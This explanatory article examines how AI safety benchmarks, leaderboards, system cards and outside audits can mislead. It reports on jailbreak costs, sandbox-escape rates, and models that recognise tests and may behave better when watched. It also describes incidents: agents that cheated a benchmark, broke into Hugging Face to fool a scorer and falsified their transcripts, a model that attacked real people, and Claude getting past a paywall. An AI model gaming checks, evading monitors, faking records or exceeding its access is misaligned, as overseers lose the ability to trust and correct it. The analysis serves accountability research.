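Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests to a closed model. The provider's filter blocks 60, and the model refuses 30 of the 40 that get through. Counting every blocked or refused request gives a safety score of 90%. Ubicloud's rule counts only the 40 requests that reached the model, which gives 75%. Neither figure shows how the model would do with no filter, because the 60 blocked requests were probably the most blatant, and the model might have refused nearly all of them anyway.

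Ubicloud used its results to argue that open models match the leading closed ones on standard benchmarks. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) found a large gap between them on 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model broke the rules on 44% of the prompts, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16% and the best two stayed under 1%. The paper was written by employees of Scale AI, which sells testing. The two comparisons used different prompts and possibly different rules on filters, so they don't necessarily conflict. The 44% figure is more useful to someone worried about what attackers can get hold of.

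The industry consortium MLCommons lists bare models and moderated systems separately, which avoids some of the confusion. On its French-language test, Mistral Large with output moderation got a "Very Good", while two bare models, from Google and Microsoft, got a "Good". Grading moderated systems gives credit for controls that a customer can add, which is close to what Mistral asked for when it complained about FLI's method. To show how much the moderation helped, MLCommons would also need to grade the same Mistral model without it.

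MLCommons also names systems that it left out because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit the results. One was a preview version of xAI's Grok 3. A new model may therefore be missing from a leaderboard because the tester hasn't evaluated it yet or because the developer objected.

### One developer, several scores

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon within a week of each other in November 2026. Gray Swan gave both models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measured how often they cheated. Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and Neon in 8.0%.

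| Model | Release date | Cheating on tasks | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November | 18.6% | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |

The last two columns give the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. Gray Swan's summary for Hydrogen leads with other results, such as 30.7% for manipulative design, so of these figures, only the one for cheating can be compared between the two Gemini models.

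Google DeepMind's score for cheating could be 8.0% if a rater uses its newest model, 18.6% if the rater uses its worst, or 13.3% if the rater averages the two. A rival whose only model cheated in 12% of runs would rank below Google DeepMind by the first rule and above it by the other two. OpenAI's two models have such similar rates that the choice of rule barely matters, and both cheated less often than either Gemini model.

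Hydrogen and Neon are separate models, so the figures also don't show that Google DeepMind cut cheating by more than half in six days. A fair before-and-after comparison would need the model that each one replaced. The 10.6-point gap may be less general than it looks, because each scenario is worth four points. The gap could come from just three scenarios in which Hydrogen nearly always cheated and Neon almost never did.

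Which model's score should represent the company depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone choosing a product needs the result for that product. For misuse, the worst model's score is usually the most relevant, because an attacker can choose which model to attack. For cheating, an average weighted by how much people use each model would be better, but outsiders rarely have the usage figures.

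### Scoring by the cost of an attack

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's researchers ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models to estimate the cost of finding a universal (reusable) jailbreak.

| Model | Estimated cost, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58, or $24 for cyber misuse alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Nothing found; more than $14,000 |
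| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing found; more than $14,000 |

The highest figure is at least 240 times the lowest. FAR.AI calls its estimates optimistic because they assume the attacker puts in little effort. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many reusable methods. The estimates also depend on FAR.AI's software, so a better version could make every model look cheaper to break.

A percentage would hide much of this difference, because two models that each block more than 99% of harmful requests look almost the same even if one takes a hundred times as much work to defeat. But the dollar figure for the strongest models is only a lower limit, so if Anthropic's next model were twice as hard to break as Fable 5, both might appear as "more than $14,000".

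FAR.AI's July results cover none of the flagship models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have released since then. A successor may score differently from the model it replaces, so readers can check whether the live leaderboard includes the newer models. FAR.AI probably tested the strengthened version of Fable 5 that Anthropic brought back on 1 July, because it published its results four weeks after that date.

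Gray Swan's November results offer a partial check on newer models. Both GPT-6.2 models were harder to break than Gemini 4 Neon on chemical and biological misuse, the same order as in July. Gray Swan's gap was about two to four times rather than a hundred, but the two testers measure such different things that the smaller gap doesn't mean Google DeepMind has nearly caught up.

### Breaks per attempt, per person and per dollar

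Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to get past models' safeguards. It reports that 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. Only 2.8% of attempts worked, but 1,179 participants (26%) succeeded at least once.

Participants made about 1,260 attempts each on average, but nearly three quarters of them never succeeded. If every attempt had a 2.8% chance of working, almost anyone who made that many would have succeeded at least once. Many of those who never succeeded probably gave up early, and skill must have mattered too, since the people who succeeded did so 133 times each on average.

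The three ways of counting can move in different directions after a release:

- The rate per attempt falls if the new model refuses more of what people try. It can stay the same when a developer starts banning accounts after repeated attacks, although attacks become harder to sustain.
- The rate per person depends on how long people keep trying and who they are. Gray Swan's 26% also counts anyone who broke at least one of the 26 models, so it would be lower for a typical single model.
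- The cost of a reusable method can stay low even when the rate per attempt is tiny. If one attempt in 10,000 works, attempts cost a cent each and every success can be reused, then an attacker needs about $100.

A low success rate per attempt suggests that people who try once out of curiosity will usually fail, but it is weak evidence about determined attackers, who can keep trying and share what works.

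Arena's results show that repeating a request, which takes no skill, makes a model more likely to comply at least once. On average, its 15 models complied in about 15% of single runs, but they complied at least once in five runs for 28.8% of requests. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the worst of them, went from 44.2% to 68.3%. If every request had had an independent 44.2% chance of compliance in each run, the second figure would have been about 95%. So the model must have refused some requests fairly reliably and complied with others nearly every time.

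### How much a score varies between runs

The same figures give a rough idea of how inconsistent a model can be. MiniMax M3.1 Flash complied at least once on 68.3% of the requests but in only 44.2% of runs, so it must have both complied and refused on at least 30% of the requests. A tester who ran each of those requests only once would have recorded compliance or refusal more or less by chance.

The total is much steadier than any one answer because it averages over 735 requests. If these count as a random sample of such requests, a score of 15% has a margin of error of at most 2.6 points either way. On a test with 100 requests, the margin would be about seven points. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small came first with 3.6%, ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 8.4%, and that lead is probably too large to be chance.

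This leaves out mistakes by the judge. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists these as one source of "substantial uncertainty" in its grades, along with the choice of prompts and variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. Running a test again won't remove a judge's bias. If the judge scores polite refusals too generously, a new model that refuses more politely could gain points on every run.

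### Tests that have become too easy

A test is saturated when so many models score near the top that the test barely distinguishes them. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) introduced a suite of five tests as a step towards standard safety testing. Two years later, Stanford AIMS marks four of them as saturated on its HarmBench, *XSTest*, *SimpleSafetyTests* and *Anthropic Red Team* pages.

Stanford AIMS analyses these tests with a formula from school testing called the Rasch model. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each question a difficulty z, and the chance of a safe answer is

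p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

When θ equals z, the chance is 50%, and raising θ by one increases it to 73%. When θ is already three above z, the same improvement increases the chance only from 95% to 98%. Two releases can therefore improve a model equally even if the second barely changes its score, so a flat score on a saturated test is poor evidence that safety has stopped improving.

Raters eventually drop such tests, which can also lower scores. If a model gets 99% on an easy test and averages 80% on four others, dropping the easy test lowers its mean from 83.8% to 80%. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed WildGuardTest, a safety test, from a different index because the test was saturated. It also raised the share of that index built on private data from 25% to 45%, to guard against developers training for the test.

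Fixed questions also become outdated as attackers change their methods. The Anthropic Red Team test reuses prompts from people's attacks on Anthropic's early models. It is worth checking that a new model resists all of these old attacks, but passing is little evidence that it would resist the ones people try today.

MLCommons grades systems relative to a reference group of small open-weight models. If such models get safer and MLCommons updates the group, a product that hasn't changed could get a lower grade.

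### Tests that overlap, with each other and with ability

A new model may score better on several safety tests because of a single change. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three factors explained most of the differences between models across the eight benchmarks: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. If a developer trained its next model to refuse more, the model's scores could rise on every test that depends on refusals. Together, those gains would be much weaker evidence of improved safety than the same number of independent gains.

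Safety scores can also rise or fall with general ability. A more capable model may do better on truthfulness simply because it knows more. It may do worse on misuse, because a weaker model may try to help an attacker and fail. Arena's judges considered whether a model had really helped, so in some runs a model may have seemed cautious when it was only incompetent. If the next version of that model were equally willing to help but more competent, its score would get worse. The worse score would be correct in a sense, because the model would be more dangerous, but the developer's safety training might be no worse than before.

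Artificial Analysis plots its safety index against its measure of intelligence, so readers can compare a new model with others of similar ability. This comparison is better than the raw safety score for judging a developer's safety work. Someone deciding whether to release or restrict a model should give more weight to the raw score, because a model can be safe for its level of ability and still harm people.

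## Comparing one system card with the next

Independent testers can run the same test on every company's models. System cards are harder to compare, because each developer decides what to test, how to test it and which results to publish.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas: severe risks under the company's safety framework, cyber abilities, answers to harmful requests, safety as an agent, alignment, the models' welfare, and general capabilities. Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developers intend, even when nobody is trying to misuse it.

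Anthropic ran most of these tests itself. Outsiders contributed some, but Anthropic sometimes had a say in how their results were described. For the Mythos 5.2 card, the research nonprofit METR (2026) drafted a summary of its own tests, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

The developer also chooses which older models to compare a new one with, and that choice can make a result look good or bad. On Anthropic's automated audit of misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, so someone could accurately report either an improvement or a decline.

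A developer's conclusions can also change independently of its test results. In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", even though the audit results were better than Mythos 5's. It said that incidents during its cyber evaluations had made it less certain.

### Five checks before comparing two cards

1. Is this the latest version of each card? Two days after publishing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company corrected several charts that said "Mythos" where they should have said "Fable".
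2. Is it the same version of the test? The Fable 5.1 card includes results for FrontierSWE v2 and CritPT-Corrected, and scores on earlier versions of those tests may not be comparable.
3. Did the same grader apply the same pass mark? A new AI judge or new human graders can change a score without any change in the model.
4. Did the developer test the same kind of copy, with the same safeguards? METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release, and concern an early snapshot, a copy saved during training.
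5. Did the developer run the older model again on the new test?

The fourth check matters a lot for Anthropic because Mythos is the same model as Fable with looser safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because Fable's cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. A reader who compared a Mythos score in one card with a Fable score in the next could mistake that gap for a change in the model.

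Safeguards can matter even more on safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, when working as an agent, the model refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared. But Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the result describes the model alone rather than the product customers use. The safety instructions Anthropic adds on claude.ai improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. If one card reported results with those instructions and the next without them, the new model would probably look worse than it was.

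The best comparison is usually a table in the newer card for which the developer ran both models on the same test. Readers can then check the older model's figure against its own card. If its failure rate was 10% there but is 16% in the new card, the test or the grader has probably become stricter, and only the new card's figures are comparable. Comparisons with rivals' models are weaker because Anthropic mostly copies those figures from the rivals' publications or from public leaderboards.

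Human judgement makes the third check harder. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an exercise from the Mythos 5.2 card in which teams used the model on biology problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Both figures are estimates of work that nobody did, and they depend partly on what each team handed in, though the model may well be more useful. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model was still below the company's threshold for help with novel weapons, but he wanted to know what number would have crossed it.

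Anthropic attaches warnings to some comparisons. It describes Opus 5.5's election integrity results as slightly lower than Opus 5's "but within the margin of error". It calls Mythos 5.1's result on a test of covert influence campaigns inconclusive, because the test seems saturated and measures the effect on simulated people. These warnings can easily get lost when someone copies the numbers into a chart.

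### The Mythos 5.2 sandbox results

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The security press picked up one improvement in particular, as in Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. A sandbox is a closed computing environment where a model can run code without affecting anything outside. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and counted how often each model used files or credentials, such as passwords and access keys, from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the results:

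| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside files or credentials |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The number of scenarios determines how much the small gap between the last two means. If every model faced the same scenarios once, there must have been at least 359, because no smaller number can produce both 3.1% and 3.3% after rounding. With exactly 359, the gap would be a single scenario, with Mythos 5.2 failing 11 and Opus 5.5 failing 12.

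Suppose there were 1,000 for each model. The usual 95% margin of error for the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, with n scenarios each, is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Mythos 5.2's rate was 3.1% and Opus 5.5's was 3.3%, a difference of 0.2 percentage points. The margin of error on that difference is about 1.5 points, so Mythos 5.2's true rate could be anywhere from 1.7 points lower than Opus 5.5's to 1.3 points higher. These results don't show which model has the lower true rate.

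Anthropic would need about 59,000 scenarios per model for the margin of error to equal a gap of 0.2 points. Even then, a repeat of the test would detect a true gap of 0.2 points only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 120,000 scenarios per model. Nobody is likely to run that many, and a difference this small would hardly matter.

The fall from 39% is much larger than the margin of error. With 1,000 scenarios each, the margin is 3.2 points, so the true fall is between about 33 and 39 points. With only 100 each, the true fall would still be at least 25 points.

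This treats every scenario as independent. If Anthropic ran 50 scenarios 20 times each, the 1,000 results would contain less information than results from 1,000 different scenarios, because a model that fails a scenario once will probably fail it again. In the worst case, they would be worth only 50 results. The fall from 39% would still be too large to explain by chance, but the gap between the two newer models would be even weaker evidence of a real difference.

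The improvement may also have begun before Mythos 5.2. Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September and did about as well, so whatever Anthropic changed was probably already working by then. The sandbox was deliberately weak, so 3.1% is not the rate at which the model would escape from a properly secured one.

### When a model suspects a test

Chance can't explain the fall from 39%, but the newer models may have behaved better partly because they recognised the test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic had already found that Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at noticing tests, and that Mythos Preview seemed to show more awareness than Opus 4.6. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could look harmless in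 tests and act differently after release.

Two figures for Mythos 5.2 show how hard this is to measure:

- The UK's AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, a result from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).
- Anthropic found evaluation awareness in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, as reported by cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

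The first figure has a lower bar than the second, since it includes cases where the model considers that it might be in a test and then carries on as normal. For the second, an investigator examined the model's internal signals, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. Anthropic counted only scores of 6 or more, which mean that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. If the judge had given slightly higher scores, the 43% could have been much higher. The rise from 36% to 43% exceeds the margin of error only if Anthropic audited at least about 370 transcripts per model.

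The meaning of the sandbox result depends heavily on which of these figures is used. Suppose Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 96% of the scenarios and always behaved well when it did. All the failures would come from the other 4%, and the model would have failed in 3.1 ÷ 4, or about 78%, of those. That would be far worse than Mythos 5's overall rate. If it suspected a test in only 43% of the scenarios, its failure rate in the rest could be no higher than 3.1 ÷ 57, or 5.4%, and most of the improvement would remain.

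Neither percentage comes from the sandbox test, and a model is unlikely to behave perfectly every time it considers that it might be in a test. But the 3.1% alone doesn't rule out the first case. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how common evaluation awareness is but gives little or no estimate of how it affects the model's behaviour, not even whether it makes it better or worse.

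A model may also behave worse because it thinks it is in a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Some of Mythos 5's 39% could have come from the same kind of reasoning.

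But that hardly excuses the 39%, because Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested.

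OpenAI has the same problem. In early December it acknowledged that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Unrealistic data or tool responses can reveal that a task is a test. The company therefore also monitors models during training and internal use, and uses auditing agents to search for misbehaviour.

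SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* describes an OpenAI experiment in which changing a test's stated objective moved GPT-6.1 Sol's score by as much as 74 points. That is about twice the drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. The two tests are different, but the result shows that changing a test's instructions can affect a score more than a large difference between models does. Before comparing two system cards, it helps to check whether the developer published the exact prompt.

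Developers can make their results more informative, for example by making tests more realistic. Some models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did little better than chance at telling simulated coding sessions from real ones, although newer models may find it easier. Developers can also use steering, which means altering a model's internal signals to see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research notes that Mythos Preview's alignment evaluations included steering and argues that outside testers need enough access to do the same. If suppressing Mythos 5.2's awareness of tests raised its rate from 3.1% to 6%, most of its improvement over Mythos 5 would look real, whereas if the rate rose to 30%, most of it would not.

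Monitoring real use avoids the artificial setting of a test, but it counts only the behaviour it detects. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the individual outputs monitored. In the same system card, Anthropic describes the model as one of the company's most capable at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected.

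Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected. Suppose two models each misbehave ten times in 100,000 completions, and monitors catch eight of the first model's cases but only four of the second's. The second model's system card would report half the first's rate of misbehavior, although both models misbehaved equally often.

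### Late, thin and missing cards

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one that August. The delay mattered to some raters and not at all to others. It couldn't directly lower xAI's rating from SaferAI, which doesn't count cards, and testing firms could start on the model as soon as they had access. FLI's reviewers, however, have little to go on in Risk Assessment without a card.

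xAI's overall score slipped slightly between FLI's July and December 2025 editions, although the card came out more than two months before the second cut-off. So publishing the card late brought no visible gain in the total. It could still have helped a little in Risk Assessment, because declines in other domains could have cancelled that out.

A late card can also miss a rater's cut-off. Most of the Chinese models for which SemiAnalysis found safety results had none until after launch. A rater who stopped collecting evidence between a model's launch and the release of its results would have recorded none for that model, and might not correct the record until the next edition.

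A developer can publish a card for every model but leave out the tests on which the newest model did badly, and this is harder to spot than a missing card. Readers can check for it by listing the safety tests in the old card and looking for each one in the new card. A missing test may have an innocent explanation. For example, Anthropic could reasonably drop its influence campaign test now that the test seems saturated, but it should say why and preferably replace the test with a harder one.

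Some researchers assess the cards themselves. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the reporting is and does not evaluate the models. A card that describes a dangerous model well could therefore get a high mark.

### Does a fuller card raise or lower a grade?

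A more detailed system card gives a rater more to credit and more to criticise. If a scorecard covers only disclosure, the added detail can hardly lower the score. Much of the 2024 rise in the Foundation Model Transparency Index probably came from new disclosures, which earned points whether or not they reflected well on the developer.

A fuller system card that revealed poor testing could raise a company's Information Sharing grade on FLI's index and lower its Risk Assessment grade. If the two changes were equally large, the total would stay the same.

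The grades from July 2026 don't show that pattern very clearly. Meta rose in both domains, while Anthropic and OpenAI fell in both. Reviewers also criticised omissions, such as the missing data in xAI's risk assessment. A company that discloses less to protect its FLI grade is therefore probably making a mistake.

Most of the evidence that candour hurts a company concerns publicity. Transformer's headline said that Claude Mythos knows when it is breaking the rules "and tries to hide it", and the article covered findings that Anthropic had published itself. cheema could criticise the gaps in Anthropic's figures on evaluation awareness only because Anthropic had published figures. A less open company with an equally troublesome model would have avoided both the headline and the criticism.

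Raters who count reported problems could make the same mistake. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in a sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and included it in the card "for transparency". A simple count would record one incident for Anthropic and none for a developer that had never looked. It is fairer to compare how each company searched for problems before comparing how many it found.

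Even a long and candid card can understate a problem. Anthropic's earlier cards had described mild cases of models acting recklessly and disregarding evidence that they were on the real internet. When Anthropic later investigated its cybersecurity incidents, it found cases of both behaviors that it considered more serious than anything in those cards.

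## What audits, investigations and incidents add to the record

Outside reviewers can sometimes find problems that a developer missed or left out of its system cards. They do four kinds of work, all of which news stories tend to call audits.

| Kind of work | Access needed | What reviewers can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model before release | The model, preferably with its written reasoning visible | What the model does on the outsiders' own tests |
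| Reviewing a developer's report | The unredacted report, and ideally the data behind it | Whether the evidence supports the conclusions |
| Auditing compliance | A written standard, internal records and staff | Whether the company did what the standard requires |
| Investigating an incident | Logs and transcripts, and ideally the model involved | What happened, and sometimes why |

Pre-release testing by an outside evaluator can consist largely of reviewing the developer's own data. Before Claude Mythos 5 came out in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model did too well for METR to set an upper limit on its abilities, though METR still thought it probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days with the model and relied mainly on what Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks,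 a completed questionnaire and an interview.

Reviewers can accept a report's conclusion but reject its argument. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion, but only because of evidence that had come in since the report, including METR's own tests. It found the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

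None of METR's work described here is a compliance audit, because METR wasn't checking Anthropic or OpenAI against a stated standard. Anthropic's roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its own procedures is closer to one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark.

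Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then investigated. beSpacific (2026) reprinted the opening of their report, which says they spent six days at OpenAI. The full report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, summarised it in a post with the same title.

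Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes shared an unauthorised message board. They soon discovered how the benchmark generated its answers, which gave them a cheat that worked on every task. But they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, so they worked hard to make the cheating look legitimate. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The reason they wrote down most often was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

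Some agents were also looking for solutions to particular tasks, so OpenAI's first account was incomplete rather than false. The correction still matters to anyone who uses test scores. If the agents had only been looking for solutions, OpenAI could have dealt with the problem by protecting the solutions better. But agents that try to fool the scorer can make the score unreliable.

The agents also tried to falsify the record that investigators would later read. In at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. Greenblatt says these were easily spotted trial runs and that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

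The investigation OpenAI agreed to covered only the agents' behaviour in that one week, not OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own inquiry. The investigators also couldn't question the unreleased model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had shut it down. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that customers could use, accounted for only about 5% of the activity, so someone comparing products should be careful about counting the whole episode against it.

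### The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report

Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

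So the public sentence was accurate but understated how close Anthropic was to the threshold in its policy. Under that policy, progress at twice the earlier rate counts as dramatic acceleration if AI is plausibly the cause, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is too small to mean anything, like the 0.02 points that separated OpenAI from a C+, but a reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic was comfortably below the threshold.

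METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR could say this because it had seen extensive internal data. A separate METR team reviewed another part of the same report, but relied only on the report's internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who see only the report can find flaws in its argument, but they can't easily tell when it has summarised the data too favourably.

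### The November assessment

METR published its fuller assessment on 5 November, the same day as its review of the August report. Over eleven weeks, it had conducted about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

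The main correction came from models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these models make it hard to believe that progress was steady apart from one jump with Mythos, as someone who looked only at public models could argue. The unreleased models also raised the benchmark-based estimate from 1.7, the figure in one of Anthropic's system cards, to 1.9. That rise is small compared with the uncertainty, since METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 and other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9.

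METR based its case only partly on benchmarks, and outsiders can't check much of its other evidence. According to a note at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to list the kinds of evidence it had seen but couldn't describe, such as estimates of algorithmic progress.

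The conclusion still has some value despite the redactions, because METR had publicly disagreed with Anthropic before and was free to state its main findings. But a reader who trusts the figure of two is mostly trusting METR's judgement, and Brinsa notes that METR's team was not unanimous.

In a securities filing that week, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought the company had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. METR's assessment may have hastened the change, though Anthropic was clearly close to making it anyway.

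### Why the grades don't reflect these events yet

FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its current grades cannot reflect the break-in at Hugging Face. They also predate Anthropic's 9 October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Bot Mutiny separately reports that Anthropic has confirmed Claude got past a paywall in Georgia to collect vote counts for an internal statistics project, without anyone asking it to.

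The cut-off explains only part of the delay. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI said at the Black Hat security conference that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. That was before FLI's cut-off, but FLI's reviewers could not have known about it when they graded the company. A grade can therefore be wrong about the period it covers, and the rater may find out only in time for the next edition. A rater that stopped collecting evidence in early August would have had OpenAI's explanation of the break-in but not METR's.

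Even when FLI counts these incidents, the direct effect on the overall score could be small. Major Safety Incidents & Response is one of nine indicators in Current Harms. If reviewers weighted all nine equally and OpenAI went from a B (3.0) to an F (0) on this one, its domain score would fall by 3.0 ÷ 9, or 0.33. Its overall score would fall by a sixth of that, about 0.06. One reviewer changing their mind can move the score by the same amount. Reviewers can give the indicator more weight, and they may also mark OpenAI down for risk assessment or governance, but an incident this serious won't necessarily cause a large change in the overall score.

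### Should disclosing an incident lower a score?

If a company loses points whenever it reports an incident, it has a reason to keep quiet. How strong a reason depends on how likely the incident is to come out anyway. Suppose a company loses d points if it discloses an incident and h points if it hides the incident and somebody else reveals it. If the chance of that happening is p, hiding it is the better choice for the company's score whenever

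p × h < d

If the penalty for disclosure is 0.1 points and the chance of exposure is 20%, the penalty for hiding would have to exceed 0.5 points to make honesty worthwhile. That is about what xAI lost across all six domains in July. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the penalty would have to exceed 2.0 points, which is more than the total score of six of the nine companies in FLI's index. Raters can't threaten a company with a loss that large, so harsher penalties for concealment won't make honesty worthwhile when exposure is unlikely.

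If raters instead stopped penalising incidents that companies report themselves, a company whose agents had attacked somebody could get the same score as one whose agents hadn't, which would make the score much less useful. It seems better to judge the incident equally harshly whoever reveals it, and to give separate credit for a prompt and detailed report. FLI's indicator covers both the incident and the response, so its reviewers can already do something like this, but the published letter grade doesn't show whether they do.

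Readers should also consider what they would have assumed without the disclosure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought somewhat better of Anthropic after reading the August report, even though parts of it alarmed him. He had expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected the company to admit to all of them. He added that his improved opinion assumes Anthropic isn't leaving out the worst.

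His reasoning makes sense if most developers have similar problems, and some evidence suggests they do. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in its Frontier Risk Report. A major developer that has disclosed none probably hasn't looked or hasn't told anyone. METR wants companies to log every incident and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. In the formula above, reliable logs that outsiders could inspect would raise p, so a rater could penalise incidents without rewarding silence as much.

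### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Even with its new survey questions about companies' ties to outside evaluators, FLI found almost no truly independent review.

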